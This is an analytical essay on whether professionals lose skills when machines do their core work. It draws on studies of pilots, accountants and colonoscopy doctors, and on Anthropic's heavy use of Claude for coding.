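# Do Professionals Lose Their Skills When Machines Do the Core Work? The Evidence and the Analogies with Horses, Mental Arithmetic and Recorded Music

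## What it means for a profession to lose a skill

Deskilling is a fall in the skill that workers have or that their jobs require. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces worry about it to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery took over work that people had done by hand. The worry has come back because doctors, lawyers and programmers now pass central parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, engineers increasingly tell Claude what to build and review what it produces, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. One employee quoted there, who started handing work to Claude in earnest about a year ago, says it is now "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself".

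Whether this employee has lost a skill depends on what "deskilling" means, and writers use the word in three ways. *Skill loss* is the decline of a person's ability through lack of practice. *Failure to learn* means never acquiring an ability, because a tool did the tasks on which a beginner would have practised. *Job deskilling* is a change in the work so that it needs less skill, whoever does it.

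Skill loss, failure to learn and job deskilling can each happen alone, even within one software team. If a programmer with twenty years' experience gives all the coding to an agent (an AI program that carries out a long task by itself) and spends the day looking for design flaws in the results, after two years they may write worse code by hand. This is skill loss, although the job requires as much skill as before. A graduate who joins the team and never programs without the agent has no earlier ability to lose, so theirs is only a failure to learn. If the firm instead lets one architect make every design decision and has everyone else approve changes against a checklist, that is job deskilling, but a team member who writes software at home in the evenings stays as good as before.

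The medical literature has its own terms for some of this. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reserve "deskilling" for the loss of a skill and call the failure to learn one "upskilling inhibition". Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the more common term "never-skilling" for that failure and add "mis-skilling", meaning that a trainee acquires a flawed competence that passes for real learning. The differences in remedy matter more than the names. Practice may restore an ability that has faded but not one that never formed, and training cannot put skill back into a job whose designers have removed it.

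### Braverman and the design of jobs

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, set out the theory of job deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the craftsman, who decides how to do a piece of work and then does it. Employers cannot easily set the pace of such workers, because only the workers know how the work is done and how long it should take. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, had advised employers to collect that knowledge, move the planning into an office and give each worker detailed instructions. Braverman argued that twentieth-century managers largely followed this advice, separating the planning of work from its execution. The work left on the shop floor takes little training, so employers can hire cheaper people to do it. Machines contribute to this process, but Braverman attributed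 it to how managers divide the work.

Natali and colleagues cite Braverman when they describe a doctor who once diagnosed patients and now validates software's recommendations. They treat this change in the job and the decay of the doctor's own competence as one process. The two often occur together, but Braverman's claim is about the job and would hold even if no doctor forgot anything.

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s the bakers were Greek men who judged by smell and sight when the bread was ready. By the 1990s their successors tapped icons on a screen, and one of them joked to Sennett, "Baking, shoemaking, printing—you name it, I've got the skills", meaning that she needed none. Their labour had also become cheaper, as Braverman would have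 predicted. But the old work had burned the men's arms and strained their backs, and the new work was open to women as well as men. Appiah counts this as a gain that came from the deskilling itself.

The main reply to Braverman is that technology also creates skilled work. The economist David Autor (2024) lists trades that once paid well but are now antiquated or automated, including farriery, typesetting and fur-trapping. He contrasts these with the work of oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers, whose jobs did not exist until a technical or social innovation created a need for them. New skilled work can also develop within an existing job. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, whose research Appiah describes, watched pulp mills in the southern United States change to computer control in the 1980s. The operators stopped judging pulp by touch. At one mill they used the time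 this freed to anticipate and prevent problems, and an operator told Zuboff that "just thinking has become part of my job".

Autor's point concerns the whole economy over decades. It offers little to a fifty-year-old typesetter, and it assumes that when a machine takes one kind of skilled work, people will find another kind that the machine cannot do. Evidence from Anthropic on that assumption is mixed. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise and the ability to implement. The reply to Braverman would predict this shift, but junior technical positions now make up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

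But machines may become good at judgment too. Anthropic's staff chose 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn. They showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's step or the human's was better. It picked the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best of April 2026. Because the staff deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong, these figures do not show how Claude compares with researchers in general. Still, the rise over five months weakens the case for expecting people to move up to judging and leave the doing to the tool.

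### Assisted and unassisted performance

*Cognitive offloading* is the use of something outside the head, such as a written shopping list or a satellite navigation system, to reduce the mental work a task requires. People acquire and keep skills through practice. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reason that someone who offloads the practice itself will learn less, or will slowly forget what they had learned.

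Cash and colleagues expect the damage from offloading work to AI to be limited. Arithmetic and flying are learned skills, whereas working memory and selective attention are general capacities that many skills use. Psychologists have tried for years to improve those capacities through training, but people mostly just get better at the trained task. Since practice barely improves these capacities, they may not decline much without it. Cash and colleagues present this only as likely, because schooling does seem to shift general abilities a little and nobody has yet followed people through decades of offloading to AI.

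To find out whether a skill has declined, a researcher has to keep two measures apart. *Assisted performance* is how well the person and the tool do the task together, and *unassisted performance* is how well the person does it when the tool is absent. A simple calculation shows why assisted performance cannot stand in for the other. Call the fraction of the task that the worker hands over the delegation share, *d*. If the tool gets a proportion *t* of its cases right and the worker gets a proportion *u* of the remainder right, then

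assisted performance = *d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *u*

Suppose *d* is 0.9. In the first year the tool is right 90% of the time and the worker 80%, which gives an overall accuracy of 89%. Some years later the tool has improved to 95% and the worker, out of practice, has dropped to 40%. Overall accuracy is now 89.5%, so the employer's records show a slight improvement even though the worker's skill has halved. When *d* reaches 1, the worker's ability no longer affects overall accuracy.

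In real work, people also check what the tool gives them, which makes their own skill matter more. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and an AI sorted pictures of similar birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were better than the AI at the birds, and people with the AI's advice did better than either alone. The AI was better at the reviews, and people who had its advice overruled it too often, which made the result worse. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, discusses a randomised trial in which doctors with access to a language model did not significantly outperform those with conventional resources, while the model alone outperformed both groups. So people using a tool can do better or worse than the tool alone, and their joint result does not show how well they would do without it.

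The two measures can move in opposite directions. Cash and colleagues describe high-school students who learned a new piece of mathematics. Those who could have an AI solve the practice problems outright did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone sat without AI.

### What it takes to show skill loss

The mathematics experiment is good evidence of failure to learn, but it cannot show skill loss because the students did not have the skill when they started. To show loss, a researcher has to measure people's skill before they get the tool. Many of the studies that alarm people lack this earlier measurement. Appiah mentions a British study in which several hundred people took a critical thinking test and described their use of AI. The younger participants relied on AI more and scored lower. AI may have weakened their critical thinking, but it may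 also be that people who find such thinking hard are quicker to ask a chatbot, or that the younger group would have scored lower anyway.

The second measurement has to come after a period of use, with the tool switched off. The study also needs a comparison group that went without the tool over the same period, because scores can change for other reasons, such as harder cases or busier or older staff. The estimated skill loss is the fall in the users' scores minus the fall in the comparison group's. If the users' scores fall by ten points and the others' by four, the tool accounts for six, provided the groups were alike to begin with. The colonoscopy study that nearly every writer on the subject cites had no comparison group.

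Few studies come close to this standard. Natali and colleagues searched the medical literature on AI and deskilling and kept 22 papers. Six reported interviews about people's views and fears, and the other 16 were reviews, conceptual analyses, essays and opinion pieces. Interviews can show that radiologists worry about their skills, but they do not measure how well a radiologist reads a scan alone. In medicine, at least, the number of papers is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence.

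### How much of the work machines now do

The question has become more pressing because the share of work delegated to machines has risen very fast in some trades. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its systems before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Montoro (2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude's share of code contributions passed 90% in September.

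That figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or say how much of the code goes into use without human edits. Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job, so the share of the whole job that is delegated must be lower than 90%. But coding is the part that most programmers spent years learning to do. Reviewing code might keep some of that skill in use, but people can only review so much. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

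Anthropic sells the tool and uses it unusually heavily. Most employers are surely some way behind, but they are moving in the same direction. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, average use was 20 hours a week. On GitHub, the main site where programmers keep shared code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

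### The argument from history

Nobody has yet watched a profession work for twenty years with machines doing its core work, so people argue from older cases. Appiah's essay is the fullest recent version of the argument. "Every advance has cost something," he writes, and his many examples include writing, which weakened the memory of the bards, the sextant, which replaced sailors' close reading of the stars, calculators, which harmed mental arithmetic, and the gramophone, which led amateur pianists to stop playing at home. In most of these cases, he argues, individuals became less accomplished while people as a whole could do more. Other writers add the horse, which motor vehicles replaced for work but which plenty of people still ride.

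Appiah thinks the useful comparison is between people who use AI and people who do not, both doing the job as they normally would. By that standard, a drop in unassisted performance matters little as long as the tool is available. He makes an exception for skills that people rarely need but must have when a system fails, though he thinks it may be enough for a few people to maintain them. The US Naval Academy, for example, brought back basic celestial navigation because an enemy might jam satellite signals. He is more afraid of losing judgment, imagination and empathy, which he regards as part of being human rather than as backups.

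Some readers conclude from this history that the loss is harmless, because people gave the same warnings about calculators and engineers still build bridges. The optimists whom Natali and colleagues review reason this way when they compare AI to the stethoscope. Other readers conclude that the loss is certain, because people have lost the skill that each such tool replaced. The psychologist Gary Klein takes this view furthest. He describes a "second singularity" at which people have delegated so much for so long that they have permanently lost their know-how.

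These conclusions answer different questions, and both could be true, or neither. It is open to doubt whether professionals are certain to lose their skills, because the effect depends on how they use the tool. In the mathematics experiment, another group of students had an AI tutor that probed what they knew instead of giving them answers, and they did no worse on the final test than students who had worked without AI. Whether the loss is harmless depends largely on whether anyone still needs the old skill to check the new tool. A person who has forgotten long division can trust a calculator because it does not get sums wrong. Generative AI does make mistakes, and Appiah himself wants skilled people to treat its output "as a hypothesis to test". The calculator is a poor precedent if programmers need to be able to write code to notice when Claude's code is wrong, because they are then ceasing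 to practise the skill that makes delegation safe.

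## Skill loss through disuse: pilots and accountants

Psychologists have measured skill loss for more than a century, usually by training people, having them stop and testing them again later. These experiments show roughly what happens when someone stops doing a task completely. Professionals who work with automation seldom stop completely, because they still supervise the machine and sometimes do the task themselves. Studies of pilots and accountants who relied on automated systems for years are therefore closer to the situation of a programmer who uses a coding agent.

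### How fast an unpractised skill declines

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of skill loss that pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews it in detail. The loss was measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. It was 0.01 less than a day after training, which is practically nothing, and 1.40 after a year or more without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person's score after that longer gap was lower than about 92% of scores straight after training.

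Skill loss only loosely follows the usual forgetting curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. In the 1998 data, the loss was faster after 90 days than between 29 and 90 days. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year, so the figure of 1.40 is based on about four results. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013), limited to skills that matter to organisations, generally found smaller losses, such as 0.71 after three to six months.

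Tatel's dissertation led to a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools 457 reports on skills that involve movement. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy and by 0.06 when they measured speed. People who stopped practising lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about thirteen. These monthly rates are averages, so they don't show whether people lose more skill in the first month than in the twelfth. Someone out of practice can also often stay accurate by slowing down, and a test that scores only accuracy would miss that loss.

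Mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues put the average loss at 1.15 for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment on instrument flying that showed the same difference. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

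Practice past the point of mastery, which psychologists call overlearning, may slow the decline. A person who keeps drilling a task after getting it right might not score higher that day but should remember it for longer. Driskell and colleagues (1992) found that overlearning improved later performance by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 87% of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to work out how much extra practice people had done. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from reaching a stage where a person does the task quickly and with little attention. Soldiers who repeatedly assemble and disassemble their weapons reach this stage, but most trainees never do.

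Overlearning probably protects hand-eye skills more than mental skills. Casner and colleagues infer from the 1971 experiment that hand-eye skills need thorough learning and then occasional practice, whereas mental skills need frequent practice however well a person first learned them. Doctors and programmers mostly delegate mental work, so a long career before the tool arrived may protect them less than they expect.

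### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this kind of forgetting becomes dangerous when people supervise machines. The paper is mainly about industrial plants that operators run from a control room.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer can't automate, which in practice are watching the system and taking over if it fails. Both tasks need skills that operators used to maintain by doing the routine work the machine now does.

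Taking over from an automatic system requires a feel for the controls. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the process like a beginner. But operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

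Taking over also requires knowledge, which people recall more easily if they use it often. Besides general knowledge of the plant, the operator needs a picture of what it is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Watching the system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator will also have trouble checking those decisions.

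The more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

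The argument applies only where a human is the fallback. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator's lost skill matters much less if the machine can shut itself down safely and cheaply, but an aircraft in flight cannot do this. Three decades after Bainbridge's paper, a review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the idea to training and written procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already given the example of companies that train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think when the instructions don't cover a situation.

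### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner and colleagues tested how well airline pilots fly without automation. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and put them in a simulator at NASA for about five hours. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out any task they asked for, but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

The first part of the experiment tested hand-flying. The pilots followed a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display showing which way to steer), and by hand using only the basic instruments. Almost nobody went off course. As the pilots arrived in the airport area, they strayed from their assigned speed on 8% of occasions on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty. The differences were not statistically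 significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate loss.

In the second part, the pilots flew without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. They had to navigate by radio beacons, as they had all learned to do early in their training. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping such a picture in mind and updating it is "flat-out intellectual work". Four pilots failed to make a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind.

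In the third part, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of such failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
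| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots saw that something was wrong, but many were slow to identify the problem or kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which is part of the correct response, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

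The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when they navigated by themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their mental skills by closely following what the computer does, and lose them if their minds drift. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that some pilots may be less attentive in general and would make more mistakes in a simulator even if their skills had not declined.

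The study is better evidence of poor unassisted performance than of skill loss. Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had flown without it. They might always have been bad at diagnosing faults. The three parts also differed in difficulty and in how much practice the pilots had had. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever practised navigating by radio beacon. The gap between hand-flying and navigation might therefore reflect recent practice more than any difference between manual and mental skills. However, only two pilots ever practised without both autopilot and flight director, and the group still flew reasonably well that way, which counts against this explanation.

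The results match those of the 1971 experiment, which did have earlier scores for its pilots, and this makes the interpretation more believable. But the evidence is thin given how heavily people rely on it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation the best-established template for deskilling, and the study it cites for this is the same study of 16 pilots.

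### Accountants who lost their software

People only find out how they would manage without an automated system when they stop using it. A Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees withdrew a program that its accountants had depended on. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues describe the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and, more fully, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The 2018 paper reports that the firm had used the program for more than a decade, but the 2023 paper reports seven years of use, from 2008 to 2015.

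The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, and each year's share is called depreciation. Finnish rules allow the amount in the company's accounts to differ from the amount in its tax return, so an accountant has to track the difference, which otherwise grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. The program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. It made no errors that the accountants knew of, and queries from the tax office, once routine, became rare.

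In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system because they wanted one system for the whole company. The accountants now had to calculate depreciation in spreadsheets, and several found that they no longer knew how. They had also forgotten, or had never known, that some of the steps existed. They had been asked before the change what the new system should do, but as one explained, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically." The function that allocated the depreciation differences was considered a luxury and left out. Nobody did the allocations by hand, and the balance sheets stopped matching.

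The tax office and the firm's clients began asking about the errors some months after the change. Until then the managers had not suspected a problem, partly because they had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But that accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, once asked an accountant where a figure in a tax report came from, and the accountant said it came from the program's report.

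The accountants recovered their skills slowly. The firm first paid consultants from the software company to trace the errors. The accountants studied the tax rules and worked backwards from old records to learn how the program had reached its figures. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals, and the managers required them to attend outside courses. By mid-2017, about two years after the program was withdrawn, the group's skills were clearly improving.

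Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. An accountant with a burdensome task can do it attentively, which is slow at first but builds skill and makes the task easier. Or the accountant can hand it to the program, which brings immediate relief. Because the program works, the accountant becomes complacent and pays less attention to how it gets its results, to changes in the rules and to whether the output is right. At this firm, the accountants rarely opened the program's explanations of its calculations. One stopped listening in training sessions, and another answered the tax office's questions by pasting in text from the program. As skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which makes the program even more attractive. In a second loop, managers see good results and stop insisting on training.

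Bainbridge argued that people stop practising when their work is automated. The loop plausibly adds that they then also stop wanting to understand it. But the evidence comes from interviews at one firm, mostly about past events, and nobody tested the accountants' skill at any stage. Only four people in the later study had experienced the erosion themselves, and "erosion" is partly the wrong word for some of them. One of the three people the researchers interviewed closely for the first paper had never handled fixed assets without the program, so she had largely failed to learn the skill rather than lost it.

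In June 2026 Rinta-Kahila told *Scientific American* ("Is AI ruining our skills?") that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it automates thinking and interpretation. It also makes mistakes, whereas the accounting program gave its users no reason to check it. People who often catch an AI's errors may stay more alert than the accountants did. If so, this protection against skill loss would weaken as the AI made fewer errors.

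### Whether people notice their own decline

The accountants discovered what they had lost only after the program was gone. While they had it, their reports were correct and nobody complained, so they saw no sign of the loss in their daily work. Knowing what the task involves was part of the skill, which made the loss harder to notice. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers about what they did to maintain their skills. They did not rely on the writers' estimates of how much skill they had lost, because professionals may not know.

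People who stop doing a task do seem to notice that their skills have slipped. Tatel cites a study of trainee surgeons who had spent time away doing research, in which both the trainees and their supervisors thought the trainees' technical skills had declined. In another study, military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had rarely performed while away. These are also opinions, not test results, but they point in the expected direction. By contrast, an accountant who has produced correct tax reports every year with software can easily believe that they still know how to produce one without it. AI users' survey answers that their skills are fine are therefore weak evidence that they have kept those skills.

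### Relearning time

Suppose a programmer could once solve 80% of a set of problems by hand. After two years of handing everything to an agent, the programmer solves only 40%, but a week of practice brings the score back to 80%. The quick recovery suggests that the programmer had kept most of the skill but couldn't readily use it, even though the score had halved. A beginner who also scored 40% might need a year to reach 80%.

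Relearning time is therefore a second measure of skill loss, alongside unassisted performance. One way to express it is as the share of the original learning time that a person saves the second time round:

saving = (original learning time − relearning time) ÷ original learning time

If the programmer first took 50 weeks to reach 80% and later took one week to get back there, the saving is 98%. Someone who never learned the skill needs the full 50 weeks, so the saving is zero. The measure helps to distinguish skill loss from failure to learn, which a single test cannot do.

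In the earliest experiments on skill loss, people learned a skill, stopped practising it and returned to it later. In a study published in 1906, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, left it for just over two years and retrained for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type over five months and returned to it after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these and similar experiments, people usually could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill faster than they had learned it. The researchers mostly tested themselves or a few colleagues, so the result is suggestive at best.

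Relearning also makes skill loss harder to measure, because taking a test is a form of practice. If people do a task 20 times and the researcher averages the scores, the later attempts will hide some of the loss visible in the first. *Procedural skill retention and decay* calls for researchers to measure skill loss and relearning separately.

Which measure matters more depends on how much warning people get. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail has seconds or minutes, so only the first attempt counts. A programmer whose agent is unavailable for a month can work badly for a week and still recover. The accountants had time to relearn, though there were wrong balance sheets and consultants' fees in the meantime. They could learn from old records, formal courses and a software company whose staff still understood the task. Relearning would be harder in a profession where everyone had delegated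 the same work for a generation. In 1983, when most people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, Bainbridge warned that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills.

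## Lasting loss or momentary lapse: doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

A programmer who regains their old score after a week of practice had kept most of the skill. Sometimes recovery takes no practice. Suppose a driver who is used to parking sensors borrows a car without them and backs into a wall. The driver still knows how to park but waited out of habit for a warning that never came, and next time they will probably look behind them.

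This is a *lapse*, a temporary drop in performance when help a person has come to expect is missing. Skill loss is a drop that remains even when the person knows the help has gone and tries hard. One poor score without the tool could reflect either, but the two should follow different courses. A lapse can start within days of the tool's arrival and should end soon after people realise they are working without it. Skill loss should build up over months of disuse, and people need practice to reverse it.

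The remedies differ too. If doctors have lost skill, their hospital has to give them regular cases without the tool or send them for retraining. If they only lapse on days when the tool is off, extra practice may achieve little. The hospital would do better to stop switching the tool on and off, or to remind doctors when it is off and have them slow down.

Most measurements of doctors working without their AI come from colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling it back out, to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software watches the video and marks suspected growths on the screen.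 Clinics can work out the rate from ordinary records, so researchers can compare doctors' unassisted performance before and after the software arrives.

### The fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before and after four Polish centres began using it in late 2021. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI because the centres were taking part in a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

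Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), and only four doctors' detection rates rose.

Budzyń and colleagues also expressed the change as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma (the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that didn't) fell from 226/569, or about 0.40, to 145/503, or about 0.29. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the later odds were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The 95% interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

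Disuse is not a good explanation either. The doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period. In the laboratory studies of movement skills, people who stopped practising completely took more than six months to lose half the accuracy they had gained. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months while still practising without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), asked whether the doctors had simply changed their habits.

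Budzyń and colleagues suggest something close to a lapse. They suppose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes over less of the colonoscopy video when AI was marking growths. In another experiment, doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the eye-movement experiment did not test whether using AI affects how doctors perform later. The experiment makes a lapse plausible but cannot show that one happened in Poland.

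In Poland, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies on days when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, something lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, which doesn't fit a lapse confined to AI-free days. The doctors might have lost skill or looked less carefully even with the AI on, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas.

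The result also matters for trials of AI. In the later months, the detection rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, which, taken alone, looks like a benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, because using AI had made the doctors worse on the AI-free cases. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking in each trial whether the doctors doing the AI-free cases had also been using AI.

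### Objections to the Polish study

The study had neither random assignment nor a comparison group, so anything else that changed between autumn 2021 and early 2022 could have caused the decline.

The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. They rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less.

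The change in patients is a more serious problem. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than the patients the doctors saw in the autumn. The later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust fully for the reason for the examination because they did not know it for 37% of the patients.

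They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to tell a lasting loss of skill from a momentary lapse. A doctor who inspects as slowly as before but misses more adenomas has a different problem from one who has started to hurry.

In the same study, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the fall was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall significantly either. Critics whose objections Margondai and colleagues summarise think both results are hard to reconcile with real skill loss. They are wrong about the first, because the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, almost the same as the 21% fall in the detection rate.

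A better objection is that the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after (0.063) as before (0.062), and slightly more cancers. But in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique notes that cancers and large growths are much easier to see than small ones. Doctors who had become slightly less skilled or careful would miss small growths first.

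Siddique also concludes that the best doctors have the most to lose, because detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Much of the study's result therefore comes from a few doctors who started high. Some of their high rates that autumn may have been luck, since people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the better centres fell further. It would explain the fall in the average of all four centres only if they all had unusually high rates by chance that autumn.

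### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers hoped the AI would teach the doctors to see more and that the improvement would last after the doctors stopped using it.

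They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) 5 mm or larger. They used this share instead of the adenoma detection rate. The doctor judges the size by eye against an instrument, so there is no need to wait for a laboratory to confirm the type of growth. The table shows this share for the 5,013 colonoscopies. The last column compares the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI phase with the odds before it, with 95% intervals.

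| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no skill loss in either group. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps after the AI phase than before it and three found more. The inexperienced doctors found significantly more while they had the AI. Their combined rate was still somewhat higher after the AI phase than before it, mostly because doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies. Three doctors with low rates did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, is close to 1.

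The inexperienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret because their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average. They would have learned a lot in that time even without AI, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors had less left to learn, so their results are a better comparison with those from Poland.

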